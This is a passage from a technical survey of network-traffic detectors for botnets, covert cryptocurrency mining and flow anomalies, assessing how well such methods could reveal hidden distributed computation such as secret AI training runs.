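Less regular timing weakens such a detector but doesn't necessarily defeat it. When Tegeler and colleagues varied the contact times by up to 100% of the average interval, BotFinder's detection rate fell but stayed above 60%. They acknowledge that it fails when little or no statistical regularity remains.

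### Bots that act together

BotSniffer, from 2008, relies on horizontal correlation. It groups the machines in a network by the server they contact, then checks in successive time windows whether the members of a group do the same suspicious thing, such as scanning or sending similar replies to the server. To compare replies, BotSniffer has to read IRC messages, so this part goes beyond traffic analysis.

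One coincidence isn't enough for an alarm, so BotSniffer keeps a running score for each group. If more than, say, half the group responds in a window, the score changes by

ln(θ₁ / θ₀)

and otherwise by

ln((1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀))

θ₁ is the probability of such a joint response if the group is a botnet, and θ₀ is the probability if it isn't. The first change is positive and the second negative. BotSniffer raises an alarm when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the group when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α and β are the rates of false alarms and misses that the user will tolerate.

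Gu, Zhang and Lee set α to 0.005 and β to 0.01, so the test raises an alarm when the score reaches 5.3 and gives the all-clear at −4.6. If θ₁ is 0.8 and θ₀ is 0.2, each window moves the score by about 1.4, and four in a row with the same result are enough to reach a threshold. The calculation assumes that the windows are independent. This assumption fails for uninfected machines that run the same scheduled job, because their traffic coincides every time the job runs.

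In tests on 189 days of IRC traffic from a university, BotSniffer wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers, or 0.16%. All 11 false alarms came from an additional check that works on a single machine, not from comparing machines. In one case, several people in a chat channel had sent long rows of @ signs at about the same time.

BotSniffer also detected all eight botnets in the test, but Gu and colleagues had created five of them in the laboratory, with four or five bots each. One of these five contacted its server at irregular intervals, so a periodicity test on single machines missed it. The group comparison found it because the bots still carried out their commands at about the same time. This is good evidence that horizontal correlation can detect botnets that don't beacon.

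BotMiner appeared the same year, from a team that included all three of BotSniffer's developers, and it doesn't require the bots to share a server. For each connection between a machine and a server, it measures flows per hour, packets per flow, bytes per packet and bytes per second over a day. It then groups machines whose measurements are similar, even if they contact different servers. Separately, it groups machines that engage in the same suspicious activity, such as scanning, sending spam or downloading programs. The final step checks how much the groups overlap:

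overlap = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

Machines can be grouped by similar activity and by similar communication. If 10 machines scan the same port, 12 communicate alike and 8 do both, the two groups contain 14 different machines, so their overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. A machine's score is the sum of these overlaps between activity and communication groups, plus the overlaps between groups with different kinds of suspicious activity.

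Gu and colleagues tested BotMiner on ten days of traffic from a university network, after adding traffic from eight botnets to one of the days. BotMiner found every bot in six of the botnets, three of four in another, and 258 of 259 in the largest. It wrongly flagged at most about 1% of the machines on any day (9 of 871 on the worst day), and none on three of the days. Many of the false alarms came from people who had downloaded programs from websites that weren't on BotMiner's list of well-known sites.

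BotMiner's detection rates are less impressive than they look, because three of the botnets supplied 354 of the 374 bots and their recordings lacked some of the activity that BotMiner needs. The recording of the largest botnet contained only control traffic, so Gu and colleagues assumed that the activity detectors would have caught its bots scanning. The bots in the other two ran with spam and some other malicious functions switched off. Gu and colleagues ran full versions elsewhere and saw the expected spam and scanning, which makes the assumption plausible. However, BotMiner didn't have to find all of that activity in the test traffic.

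Zeng, Hu and Shin (2010) doubted that flow records were enough. In *Detection of Botnets Using Combined Host- and Network-Level Information*, they also looked for machines that contact the same address and then act alike, but only to pick suspects. Software on each suspect machine then checked for signs of infection, such as changes to system files. A company can install such software on its own computers, but an ISP normally can't install it on its customers' machines.

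### Harmless look-alikes

Many legitimate programs also report to a central server at regular intervals. The table compares some of them with a botnet and with AI training that uses a central synchroniser, as in the Decoupled DiLoCo design.

| Traffic | Many machines, one server | Short, similar messages | Regular timing | Spam, scanning or attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet with a controller | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
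| Update checks | Yes | Yes, until there is an update | Usually | No |
| Networked sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat clients | Yes | Only the automatic ones | Only the automatic ones | No |
| Training with a central synchroniser | Yes | Status messages, plus large transfers | Fairly | No |

Chat clients are the easiest to tell apart from bots. They may send short automatic messages at regular intervals to keep the connection open, but people type different things at different times. In the BotSniffer test, the group comparison raised no false alarms on 189 days of chat traffic.

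Update checks are harder to distinguish from botnet traffic, because comparing the clients only makes them look more like a botnet. Testing for periodicity doesn't help either. Gu, Zhang and Lee tested single machines for it in three recordings of ordinary traffic, each one to three hours long, and flagged 52 of 7,289 web servers (0.7%). The causes included Gmail pages checking for new mail, browser toolbars, and two computers that repeatedly checked a website for the next bus's arrival time.

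Regular, star-shaped traffic can show that a server coordinates many machines, but estimating how much they compute requires other evidence. Suppose 500 thermometers in an office building each measure a different room and report to one server every minute. Their traffic is a coordination signature, and it correctly suggests a shared task. It would still be a false alarm in a search for hidden computation, because the thermometers compute almost nothing.

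The usual remedy is a whitelist, a list of trusted services that the detector ignores. Zeng and colleagues discarded traffic to well-known sites and traffic that stayed inside their university, which cut an average of 3.9 million flows an hour to 25,000. A popular service that isn't on the list can set off alarms, as Apple's servers did with BotFinder. But a whitelist can also remove evidence of distributed computation. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged their updates through commercial cloud storage, which a company might well have on its whitelist.

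Context can help identify suspicious servers that aren't on any list. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) first finds automatic traffic by comparing the gaps between a machine's contacts with those of a perfectly regular sequence. It then scores the destination on factors such as the age of its domain name. A ten-year-old bus timetable site would look less suspicious than a domain registered last week. These clues help detect criminals who keep changing domains, but might be of little use against a project that rents its servers from an established company.

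Newer software also produces traffic that resembles beaconing. Sohail (2026) points out in *When Agents Look Like Beacons* that AI agents generate machine-paced traffic when they call remote tools, although 60-second test runs can't establish how often detectors would mistake it for beaconing.

Only the last column of the table separates the botnet from everything else, and in that column AI training matches the innocent traffic. The AT&T method, BotMiner and much of BotSniffer's group analysis depend on the difference shown there. BotFinder doesn't, so its approach would be easier to adapt to detecting hidden training. An investigator could run publicly available training software, record its traffic and build a model from it. The model would probably miss software that communicated differently, just as BotFinder missed the family it hadn't learned.

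### A detector from 2025

These botnet results date from 2007 to 2012, and control traffic has changed a good deal since. Attackers now often use Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool made for authorised tests of a company's defences. It installs a program called Beacon on each compromised machine, and the program checks in with a server at intervals the attacker chooses. The traffic can imitate that of a popular website and is often encrypted, so defenders can't rely on its content or apparent destination to identify it.

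*Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses only metadata on the size, direction and timing of messages. It first checks whether the domain name or address in the traffic belongs to a website that Cobalt Strike is known to imitate. If so, it applies a model trained to tell the real site's traffic from the imitation. Otherwise it tries several models, each trained on one imitation and on ordinary traffic in general.

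This is a harder problem than the older detectors faced, because the control traffic now imitates the innocent traffic. The tests covered imitations of four websites over encrypted and unencrypted web connections and over DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. An earlier detector for Cobalt Strike had covered only one imitation, of Amazon, and the only reported measure was accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate if 99% of the traffic is innocent.

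Parssegny and colleagues report average F₁ scores between 0.78 and 1. The F₁ score combines the detection rate R with the precision P, which is the share of alarms that are right:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 1 means the detector found every target and raised no false alarms. A score of 0.78 could mean that it found 78% of the targets and that 78% of its alarms were right. The detector also performed well on recordings of real attacks. So metadata can still expose control traffic after encryption and imitation have made its content useless for detection, at least when the detector has been trained on examples of the same imitation.

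The F₁ score depends on the base rate in the test data, so we can't conclude from it that detectors have become more accurate than BotFinder was. For example, a detector with a detection rate of 65% and a false-positive rate of 1% scores 0.75 if one server in ten is a controller, but 0.11 if one in a thousand is.

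## Detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining from its traffic

Most botnets send spam, attack websites or relay traffic, none of which takes much computing, so detecting them is only indirect evidence that traffic can expose hidden computation. Illicit cryptocurrency mining is a closer test, because its purpose is to compute and the miners usually want to keep it secret. In cryptojacking, criminals run mining programs on other people's machines. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that attributes a sixth of all malware incidents to cryptojacking by the end of 2023. Insiders also mine on their employer's or university's equipment. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues, 2019) mentions a Harvard student who mined Dogecoin on a 14,000-core supercomputer.

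### How a mining pool works

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records its transactions in a public chain of blocks. To add a block, a miner has to find a number that, when put through a hash function together with the block's contents, gives a result below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners try one number after another, and the first to succeed earns a reward.

A single ordinary machine would almost never win a block, so most miners join a pool and share the rewards in proportion to the work they do. The pool measures this work by collecting results that come close to winning. For example, if one attempt in a trillion wins the block, the pool might accept any result that one attempt in a billion achieves. A machine that makes ten million attempts a second would then submit a result every 100 seconds on average, and one in a thousand of these would win the block. Each submitted result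 is a proof of work because the miner needs about a billion attempts to find it, while the pool can check it with one calculation.

Most pools communicate with miners through a protocol called Stratum. *Detecting cryptocurrency miners with NetFlow/IPFIX network measurements* (Zayuelas i Muñoz, Suárez-Varela and Barlet-Ros, 2019) lists its main messages: the miner subscribes and identifies itself, the server sets a difficulty level and sends a job, and the miner submits results. In the paper's recorded traffic, the server sent about 20 times as much data as the miner.

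Each job builds on the latest block in the chain. When anyone adds a new block, work on the old jobs becomes worthless, so the pool immediately sends its miners new ones.

Mining uses very little data. In a test by Caprolu and colleagues, a laptop mining Monero received 832 packets in a little over four hours. If every packet was the median size of 131 bytes, the laptop received under 60 bits per second on average. A node in INTELLECT-1 averaged about half a million times that rate in each direction, though it also did far more computing. A detector that finds miners must therefore rely on something other than traffic volume.

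### The block clock

The times of new blocks are public, so an observer who can't read an encrypted connection can still check whether its packets tend to arrive just after new blocks.

Suppose a quiet connection receives a packet every 30 seconds on average. If the packets arrived at random, the chance of at least one in the two seconds after a given block would be

1 − e^(−2/30) ≈ 6.5%

The probability that packets would follow nine of ten blocks this closely by chance is about one in five billion. Ten blocks take about 20 minutes on Monero, which adds one roughly every two minutes, and about 100 minutes on Bitcoin. The test can't distinguish mining from a video stream, because a stream delivers packets so often that some always arrive just after a block.

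MineHunter, a detector from 2021, uses this clock. As Xi and colleagues describe it, it measures the delay between each new block and the next packet on a connection, and scores how closely the connection resembles mining. They tested it on recordings of mining and a similar amount of ordinary traffic. It detected 76.5% of the mining at a false-positive rate of 9.2%, much worse than the calculation above might suggest. They found that packets don't consistently follow new blocks on mining connections that carry few messages. Ordinary packets don't arrive at random either, which may account for some of the false alarms.

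Detection based on block times is harder to evade by disguising traffic, however. When Xi and colleagues tested MineHunter on mining traffic that other software had disguised, it still detected 78.8%. The detection rate of CJ-Sniffer, which compares the gaps between incoming packets with those in known mining traffic, fell from 84.4% to 14.8%. Disguise can change how packets look, but miners lose money when they receive new jobs late, so their traffic still tends to follow the block times.

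An investigator who has only flow records can't apply this test directly, because a flow record doesn't show when the packets between the first and last arrived. The mining flows that Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues recorded lasted between 5 and 30 minutes, so one record could span several new blocks. The test also requires long monitoring, which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe as its main drawback in *Cryptomining Traffic Detection via Statistical Filtering and Deep Learning*.

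### Learning from examples

Other detectors learn the patterns of mining traffic without using blockchain data. Caprolu and colleagues recorded a laptop's traffic while it ran cryptocurrency programs for Bitcoin, Monero and Bytecoin, and also during a Skype call, a YouTube video and office work. Their detector, Crypto-Aegis, classified each packet using its size, the time since the previous packet, and the average and spread of both over five packets. Half of the test data came from cryptocurrency programs. For incoming traffic, the detection rate was 97.3% and the false-positive rate was 3.4%, calculated from the published counts.

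This test was easy because it covered only three innocent activities on one laptop, and the training and test packets came from the same recordings. The rates are also per packet, so they don't show how many miners a company would find. Xi and colleagues later retrained Crypto-Aegis on a wider range of traffic, and it had a false-positive rate of 2.5% in their tests. When they added traffic sampled from a university's internet gateway, it flagged more than 30% of what it examined.

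Zayuelas i Muñoz and colleagues paired the flow records for the two directions of each connection. They calculated packets per second, bits per second and bits per packet for each direction, plus the ratios between the directions. Their ordinary traffic was recorded on a university network and contained about 1.8 million pairs of flows. They searched the content for Stratum messages and found that only 14 of these pairs were mining, or about one in 128,000. Since 14 examples are too few to train a detector, they mined several currencies themselves and added 677 flows.

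Their best classifier, a decision tree, detected 96.3% of the mining flows, and 98.0% of its alarms were correct. These percentages are consistent with a test in which it found 591 of 614 mining flows and raised 12 false alarms. The false-positive rate would then be about 0.0007%, close to BotFinder's rate in the laboratory. Some of the collected flows apparently weren't in the test.

However, the 98% depends on the mining that the researchers added. With only the 14 original flows, the same rates would give 13 or 14 correct alarms and 12 false ones, so only slightly more than half the alarms would be correct. Another classifier found 99.5% of the mining, but only one in 270 of its alarms was correct, even with the added flows.

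### Ten months on a university network

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from MineShark, which Xi and colleagues ran on their university's gateway from March to December 2023. The gateway carried an average of 3.2 million concurrent flows during that period.

MineShark takes packets in groups of 50 and lists their sizes and the time between them in order. A neural network then checks this list for the repeated exchange of jobs, results and confirmations. The order is useful because message sizes and timing vary with the currency and the miner's hardware, while the sequence of messages stays much the same.

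The neural network alone raised far too many alarms, on the order of 100,000 a day. A filter then discarded an address if most of the connections to it had resembled mining only once, which left about 100 addresses a day. MineShark ranked these higher if connections to them lasted long, looked strongly like mining and came from few machines at once. Botnet detectors sometimes do the opposite and treat a server as more suspicious if many machines contact it. On this network, a server with many simultaneous visitors was usually a popular service, and no more than two machines used the same mining pool at the same time.

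As a last step, MineShark checked suspected mining connections by searching a few packets for Stratum keywords, or by contacting the address as a miner would and requesting work. Both methods go beyond traffic analysis. The keyword search was often enough because only 17.6% of the mining connections were encrypted.

Xi and colleagues confirmed 105 pools this way, about one every three days. As in BotFinder's test at an ISP, there is no detection rate for the live network. In earlier tests on recorded data, their method detected 98.9% of the mining with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When they added mining found on the live network to the test, the detection rate fell to 82.3%. Retraining on such examples raised it to 93.3% but also raised the false-positive rate to 0.7%.

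The recorded tests also predicted the number of alarms poorly. One updated version had a false-positive rate of 0.1% in testing, but on the gateway the share of traffic that set off alarms rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. That version also tripled the number of mining addresses found, so some of the extra alarms were useful.

### Detectors from 2026

Later detectors perform better on recorded traffic. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an F₁ score of 0.99 on encrypted mining, and their classifier identified the currency correctly 99.39% of the time. They used similar amounts of mining and ordinary traffic. The mining traffic came mostly from their own network, but the ordinary traffic came from a public collection made in 2017 with 25 users, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two networks apart.

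CryptoCatch also contacts suspected pools to confirm them. Shi and colleagues write that this cuts false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%.

Wei and colleagues combine a fast filter based on 57 statistics with a slower neural network that uses the exact time of each packet. In a test on real mining traffic and simulated university traffic, the combination missed 2.57% of the mining and had a false-positive rate of 0.10%. These rates are low, but at the gateway MineShark monitored, they would still mean about 3,200 false alarms among the flows open at any moment.

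### Other ways to find miners

Commercial security systems were monitoring the same gateway as MineShark. On average they blocked a pool five days after MineShark had found it, or 19 days if the traffic was encrypted, and they never found 13 of the 105 pools. This comparison favours MineShark because it leaves out the pools that the commercial systems found first. Once they had blocked an address, MineShark had no mining traffic left to detect.

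Xi and colleagues also looked up the addresses in VirusTotal, a public service that collects reports on malicious files and websites. It had linked 28.4% of them to mining before MineShark found them and another 33.3% afterwards. The remaining 38.3% still hadn't been linked to mining when the paper was finished. Traffic analysis found pools that malware analysts hadn't reported, but the comparison can't show how many pools known to analysts MineShark missed.

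Researchers have also searched websites for mining scripts. Caprolu and colleagues cite one survey that found a script on about one in 500 of the million most popular sites, and another that found mining on 0.08% of 138 million domains. These figures are for websites, not machines that mine, so they can't be compared with the 105 pools.

Processor load is more direct evidence of computing than traffic, but Caprolu and colleagues warn that a processor monitor can mistake a video game for a miner. An insider with full control of a computer could also remove the monitor. *A Lightweight IoT Cryptojacking Detection* points out that most smart-home devices can't be programmed to collect hardware data, whereas a home router can record the traffic of all of them. Cloud operators can monitor their machines, but *CryptoGuard* (2025) notes that it is difficult to collect detailed records of program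 activity without slowing the machines down.

None of these studies measured how many miners processor monitoring or electricity bills would have revealed on the same network. They give good reasons to use traffic analysis where nobody can inspect the machines, but they don't show that it finds more miners than those methods.

### What carries over to other computation

Mining can be detected even when its traffic is less than 60 bits per second, so a low volume of traffic doesn't by itself hide a computation. Long connections and a repeated sequence of messages can be enough to detect it, and other jobs with a central coordinator could well have both.

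A private project has no public record of when its coordinator sends out work, though. In synchronised AI training, an observer who sees at least two nodes might compare the timing of their traffic instead, since all the nodes exchange data at about the same time. This would be slow, because INTELLECT-1's 45-minute rounds give 32 exchanges a day, compared with about 720 new Monero blocks. But each exchange would be much easier to see, since it involves gigabytes. The timing would match less closely in a design like Decoupled DiLoCo, where the synchroniser doesn't wait for every group.

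Detectors also depend on Stratum being public, which lets researchers join a pool and record as much mining traffic as they need. They could not do this with software that only a hidden project uses. MineShark dropped from 98.9% to 82.3% when miners used unfamiliar configurations, so it would probably drop further on an unknown protocol.

Confirming a suspicion would be even harder. A public pool accepts strangers, so its server answers when an investigator asks for work, but the operator of a private coordinator has no reason to let it answer. The investigator would have about 100 suspicious addresses a day and no quick way to clear them.

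The search for an encryption key would be almost impossible to detect this way, because each node has only one short exchange per day. MineShark would need days to collect a single group of 50 packets from such a node. There is also no outside event to compare the traffic with, because a range of keys doesn't go out of date the way a mining job does when someone finds a new block.

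## Flow anomalies, sampling and false alarms in large networks

The third premise is that an observer can tell a shared computation's traffic from everything else on the network. Most of the detectors for botnets and mining relied on recordings of similar traffic, or on signs of spam and scanning. An investigator has neither when the target is a project that runs its own software and attacks nobody. Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of the target, because it learns a model of normal traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic departs from that model by more than a threshold.

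### A model of normal traffic

The simplest model of normal traffic is an average. Suppose a link carries 100 gigabytes in a typical five minutes, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the variation) of 10. With a threshold of three standard deviations, traffic below 70 or above 130 gigabytes sets off an alarm. If the traffic follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of normal periods fall outside these limits. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a network with 41 such links would have about 32 false alarms a day. Real traffic also rises in the daytime and falls at night, so a fixed average is a poor model.

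Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004), in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, looked for anomalies across all the links of a network together. Their subspace method relies on the tendency of traffic on different links to rise and fall together. It uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the patterns of joint variation that account for most of the changes in the data. They applied it to Sprint's European network, with 49 links, and to Abilene, a network of American universities, with 41. Three or four patterns were enough to describe most of the variation on more than 40 links, and the method treats the first four as normal.

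For each ten-minute interval, the method finds the combination of normal patterns that comes closest to the observed traffic. It then measures what is left over:

SPE = ‖y − ŷ‖²

Here y lists the traffic on every link, ŷ is the closest match from the normal patterns, and SPE (squared prediction error) is the sum of the squared differences between the two. An SPE above the threshold raises an alarm.

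Suppose link A normally carries twice as much traffic as link B, for example 100 and 50 units in the afternoon and 40 and 20 at night. In one interval, A carries 70 and B carries 50. Each link has carried such amounts before, but never in this combination. The closest pair with the usual ratio is 76 and 38, so the differences are −6 and 12, and the squared prediction error (SPE) is 36 + 144 = 180. In normal intervals it would be close to zero.

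To test the subspace method, Lakhina and colleagues first made two lists of large, sudden changes in the traffic between pairs of entry and exit points. The first list contained departures from the traffic's regular daily and weekly cycles, and the second contained departures from a forecast based on recent traffic. The method, which used only the total traffic on each link, found 21 of the 26 changes on the first list and 9 of the 12 on the second. It raised 11 and 23 false alarms respectively, in about 3,000 normal intervals.

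### Entropy of addresses and ports

A bot's messages are too small to change the total traffic on a backbone link, but they may change how the traffic is distributed among addresses. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ (nᵢ/S) log₂(nᵢ/S)

Here nᵢ is the number of packets with the i-th address and S is the total number of packets. H is zero if every packet has the same address, and highest if the packets are spread evenly across addresses.

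If 16 packets go to 16 different addresses, the entropy is 4 bits. If 16 more packets then go to a single new address, perhaps a coordinator's, that address receives half the packets and each of the others receives one in 32. The entropy falls to ½ × 1 + 16 × 1/32 × 5 = 3 bits, as it would with a popular download.

The method calculates entropy separately for source addresses, destination addresses, source ports and destination ports, because events affect them differently. In a port scan, one machine tries many ports on another to find a way in. During one scan on Abilene, the busiest destination address received more than 500 recorded packets in five minutes, compared with about 30 normally. Destination addresses therefore became more concentrated, while destination ports became more scattered. The scan was hard to see in the total traffic.

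Lakhina and colleagues searched three weeks of Abilene's flow records for unusual volumes and unusual entropy, and examined all 444 anomalies by hand:

| Type of anomaly | Number |
|---|---|
| Very large transfers between two machines | 221 |
| Attacks that flood a target | 27 |
| Scans of ports or networks | 58 |
| Outages | 15 |
| Sudden crowds of visitors | 9 |
| One source sending to many destinations | 7 |
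| Unexplained | 64 |
| False alarms | 43 |

Only entropy revealed the scans and the seven cases of one source sending to many destinations, which follow the same pattern as a coordinator distributing a model to its nodes. In a separate test with recorded worm traffic, the method detected 80% of scans that made up 0.63% of the traffic between two points.

However, these results depend on careful tuning. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) ran Lakhina's code on a week of entropy data from Abilene and from Géant, a European research network. The team included Diot, who had helped develop the method. On Géant, the proportion of false alarms (apparently as a share of all alarms) varied between 3.1% and 15.8% depending on how many patterns, from two to six, they treated as normal. They found no reliable way to choose this number in advance.

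They also found that a large anomaly can become part of the model of normal traffic. One drastic event on Géant went largely undetected for this reason. This effect could be a serious weakness in a search for long computations. The Agora training run lasted 40 days, so a model built from a week in the middle of it would have learned from traffic that always included the training. Anomaly detection is better suited to finding the start of such a run than to finding one already under way.

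### Unusual does not mean malicious

Lakhina and colleagues counted only about 10% of the Abilene alarms as false, because the traffic behind the rest really was unusual. Someone looking for attacks would also count the outages, crowds, one-to-many transfers and large transfers as false alarms, which would raise the share to about two thirds. Most of the large transfers were routine speed tests by a physics laboratory.

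In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that network operators rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors, despite years of research. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), they attributed this to the serious consequences of errors, the enormous variety of traffic, the difficulty of testing, and a "semantic gap" between an alarm and an explanation that an operator can act on. They argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to its training examples, whereas anomaly detection requires finding activity unlike them. *Network Intrusion Datasets* concludes that most of these problems remain.

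The gap is probably wider for hidden computation than for attacks, because the owner of a flooded website can confirm that something is wrong, while a secret training run on its operator's own machines may not disturb anyone on the network.

One reply is that the technology has improved. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) points to newer methods for recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data, and to factories that already use machine learning to find defects, where mistakes are also expensive. The newer methods answer the part of the objection about novelty. But car manufacturers know what a correct part looks like, and no comparable standard exists for the traffic of a household or a company.

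Other researchers have tried to close the semantic gap by adding knowledge about what an alarm means. *ESAFE* (2021) labels its training data with rules that security analysts already use, so that they can understand the results. Lakhina and colleagues grouped anomalies by their effect on the four entropies, and misplaced only four of 296 examples of three known attack types. With such groups, an operator would at least know that an alarm resembled, for example, earlier port scans. Similar rules or groups for hidden computation would need confirmed cases or realistic imitations of them.

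*Detecting Botnets and Unknown Network Attacks in Big Traffic Data* (Sacramento, Medeiros and colleagues, 2020) describes FlowHacker, a system that groups machines with similar flows, assumes that the largest groups are normal, and examines the small ones with the help of blacklists. FlowHacker found botnet activity at a Portuguese telecommunications company with a few million customers. A person has to classify the small groups in the first round, and Sacramento and colleagues write that some human involvement is unavoidable when a system starts with neither known attacks nor clean traffic.

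Language models might take over some of that work. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the false alarms of older detectors as a reason to move to systems that look up relevant information and reason about each case. Such systems could greatly reduce the effort of investigating an alarm. But they can't recover information that was never in the flow records, so they would often need another source of evidence.

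### Disclosure on two networks

In 2012, Bilge and colleagues built Disclosure, a botnet detector, and trained it on examples of both botnet controllers and benign servers. They ran it on the flow records of entire networks, including heavily sampled records.

Disclosure assesses servers using three kinds of measurement. The first is flow size. Bots send and receive a small number of standard messages, so Disclosure measures the average size, the spread, the number of different sizes and how much the sizes repeat over time. The second is client behaviour. Disclosure measures the gaps between each client's contacts and checks whether a server's clients have similar gaps. It also counts flows without a matching flow in the other direction, because bots keep trying to reach a dead server long after people would have given up. The third is the time of day, because visits to an ordinary website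 fall at night while bots keep connecting.

A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, turns these measurements into a score. Bilge and colleagues trained and tested it on known controllers from a security company's list and on popular websites, which they assumed to be innocent. They then applied it to all the servers with enough flow records:

| | University network | Large ISP |
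|---|---|---|
| Sampling | None | 1 flow in 10,000 |
| Recording period in 2011 | 18 days | 40 days |
| Flows recorded per day | 1.2 billion | 400 million |
| Known controllers in the test | 892 | 2,000 |
| Popular-website servers in the test | 1,489 | 1,742 |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| Servers found in the traffic | 82,580 | 530,011 |
| Servers with enough records | 53,426 | 48,713 |
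| Servers flagged at the 1% setting | 12,383 (23%) | 4,937 (10%) |
| Left after the reputation filter | 1,779 | 1,516 |

The similar detection rates are encouraging, since the ISP recorded only a tiny fraction of its traffic. But the share of servers flagged is far above 1% on both networks. If the false-positive rate had been 1%, only about 530 of the servers flagged on the university network would have been false alarms, and the other 11,850 or so would have been real controllers. At a detection rate of about 65%, that implies more than 18,000 controllers in total, over a third of all the servers examined. The same calculation for the ISP gives about 7,000 controllers, or one server in seven. Both numbers are too high to be believable, so the false-positive rate must have been above 1%.

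More likely, the 1% applies only to popular websites. These have large audiences who visit at different times, read different pages and visit less at night, so their traffic is very different from a botnet's. Most servers aren't like that. A mail server, a company's backup system or a machine that collects sensor readings may have a few clients that all run the same program. The random forest's training data included no harmless servers of this kind. The port numbers fit this explanation, because most of the servers that Disclosure flagged at a slightly stricter setting used ports above 1024, whereas websites normally use port 80 or 443.

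Malfunctions also caused some false alarms. Even among the popular websites, Bilge and colleagues found cases where a few clients kept sending the same data at regular intervals and got no answer.

Bilge and colleagues reduced the number of alarms with reputation data from three public services that track malicious activity. Their filter scores the network that hosts a server and discards the alarm if that network has a good record. It removed 86% of the alarms at the university and 69% at the ISP. However, they made the filter stricter until few enough alarms remained to check by hand, so these reductions don't show that the remaining alarms were right. A hosting company's history of spam and malware is also weak evidence about whether one of its customers is training a model.

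At the strictest setting, Disclosure flagged none of the popular websites in the test and found about a third of the known controllers. It still flagged 132 servers on the university network and 960 at the ISP. After the reputation filter, 20 remained at the university and 91 at the ISP. The detailed results are less certain than the paper's introduction, which describes all 111 as verified controllers. Web searches linked 36 of them to malicious software. At least ten seemed to be legitimate, and many of the others were offline when checked about three weeks later.

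### Detectors on unfamiliar networks

Newer detectors have a similar problem on networks they weren't trained on. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained several models on one public traffic dataset and tested them on another, then swapped the two. A random forest did best on the dataset it was trained on, but its performance fell sharply on the other in both directions. The datasets had only seven features in common, which may explain part of the drop.

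Other tests had similar results. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews two. In one, four classifiers went from nearly perfect accuracy to the level of guessing. In the other, on industrial networks, F₁ scores fell by up to 30 percentage points. In *Adaptive Artificial Immune Networks for Mitigating DoS flooding Attacks* (2024), a detector for flooding attacks had a false-positive rate of 1.9% on a standard dataset and 8.3% on a university's traffic, and its detection rate fell from 98.1% to 92.3%.

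Some patterns that a detector learns on one network also appear on others. *NIDS Neural Networks Using Sliding Time Window Data Processing with Trainable Activations* (2024) tested neural networks on separately recorded traffic. The results varied drastically between training runs, but in some cases the networks found over 99% of port scans. A port scan looks much the same everywhere because the scanning program creates the pattern. The large, repeated transfers of AI training also come from the software, so a detector might recognise them on an unfamiliar network. The false-positive rate would be harder to carry over, since it depends on what else people use that network for.

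The standard test collections aren't much help in judging how a detector would perform when its target is rare. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) tests a new botnet detector on traffic from 2011 in which 646 of 19,135 flows, or about one in 30, are malicious. With malicious flows that common, a detector could get most of its alarms right and still be useless in a search for something rare.

### What sampling leaves out

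The bot in the AT&T example contacted its controller about every 91 seconds, which is 949 times a day. If a network records one flow in 10,000, an average of 0.095 of those contacts enter the records each day, or one every ten and a half days. Disclosure needed at least 20 records of a server on the ISP's network. To produce 20 in a day, about 210 such bots would have to be in view:

20 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 210

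This is an average, so 210 bots would still produce fewer than 20 records on nearly half of all days. Reaching 20 on 95% of days would take about 295 bots. Fewer bots are needed over a longer period. In the 40 days that the ISP recorded, five or six would leave about 20 records between them. Bilge and colleagues don't give a time limit for collecting the 20 records, but only 9% of the servers at the ISP had that many, while 65% of those on the university's unsampled network had the 50 required there.

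Sampling also removes information about the timing of individual machines' traffic. Two records of the same bot are typically days apart, too far to show a 91-second rhythm. Bilge and colleagues found that most of their measurements worked better on the unsampled network, except the count of flows without a match in the other direction. This is surprising, because a router that records so few flows will usually record only one direction of an exchange, so the count may have measured something other than dead servers. Sampling seems to affect entropy less. According to a study Bilge and colleagues cite, this is because a random sample keeps roughly the same distribution of addresses and ports as the full traffic.

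Whether a router samples flows or packets makes an enormous difference for AI training. Abilene and Géant sampled packets, one in 100 and one in 1,000. With packet sampling, the probability that a flow of n packets appears in the records is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the fraction of packets recorded. At one in 10,000, a six-packet message from a bot has a 0.06% chance of appearing. A 10-gigabyte update from an INTELLECT-1 node consists of nearly 7 million packets of 1,500 bytes. About 670 of them would be recorded, enough to estimate the size of the transfer to within about 4%.

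If the router instead recorded one flow in 10,000, and the node sent each update as a single flow, its 32 uploads a day would produce one record about every ten months. A node in the key-search example, with its one short exchange a day, would appear about once in 27 years. A heavily sampled network could therefore still provide good evidence of today's distributed training if it samples packets rather than flows. It would provide almost no evidence of a job that rarely communicates.

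### A thousand nodes among a hundred million lines

Suppose a country has 100 million internet lines, and 1,000 of them serve hidden nodes. If a detector with Disclosure's test results (65% detection and 1% false positives) examined every line, it would raise 650 correct alarms and 999,990 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,540 would be correct.

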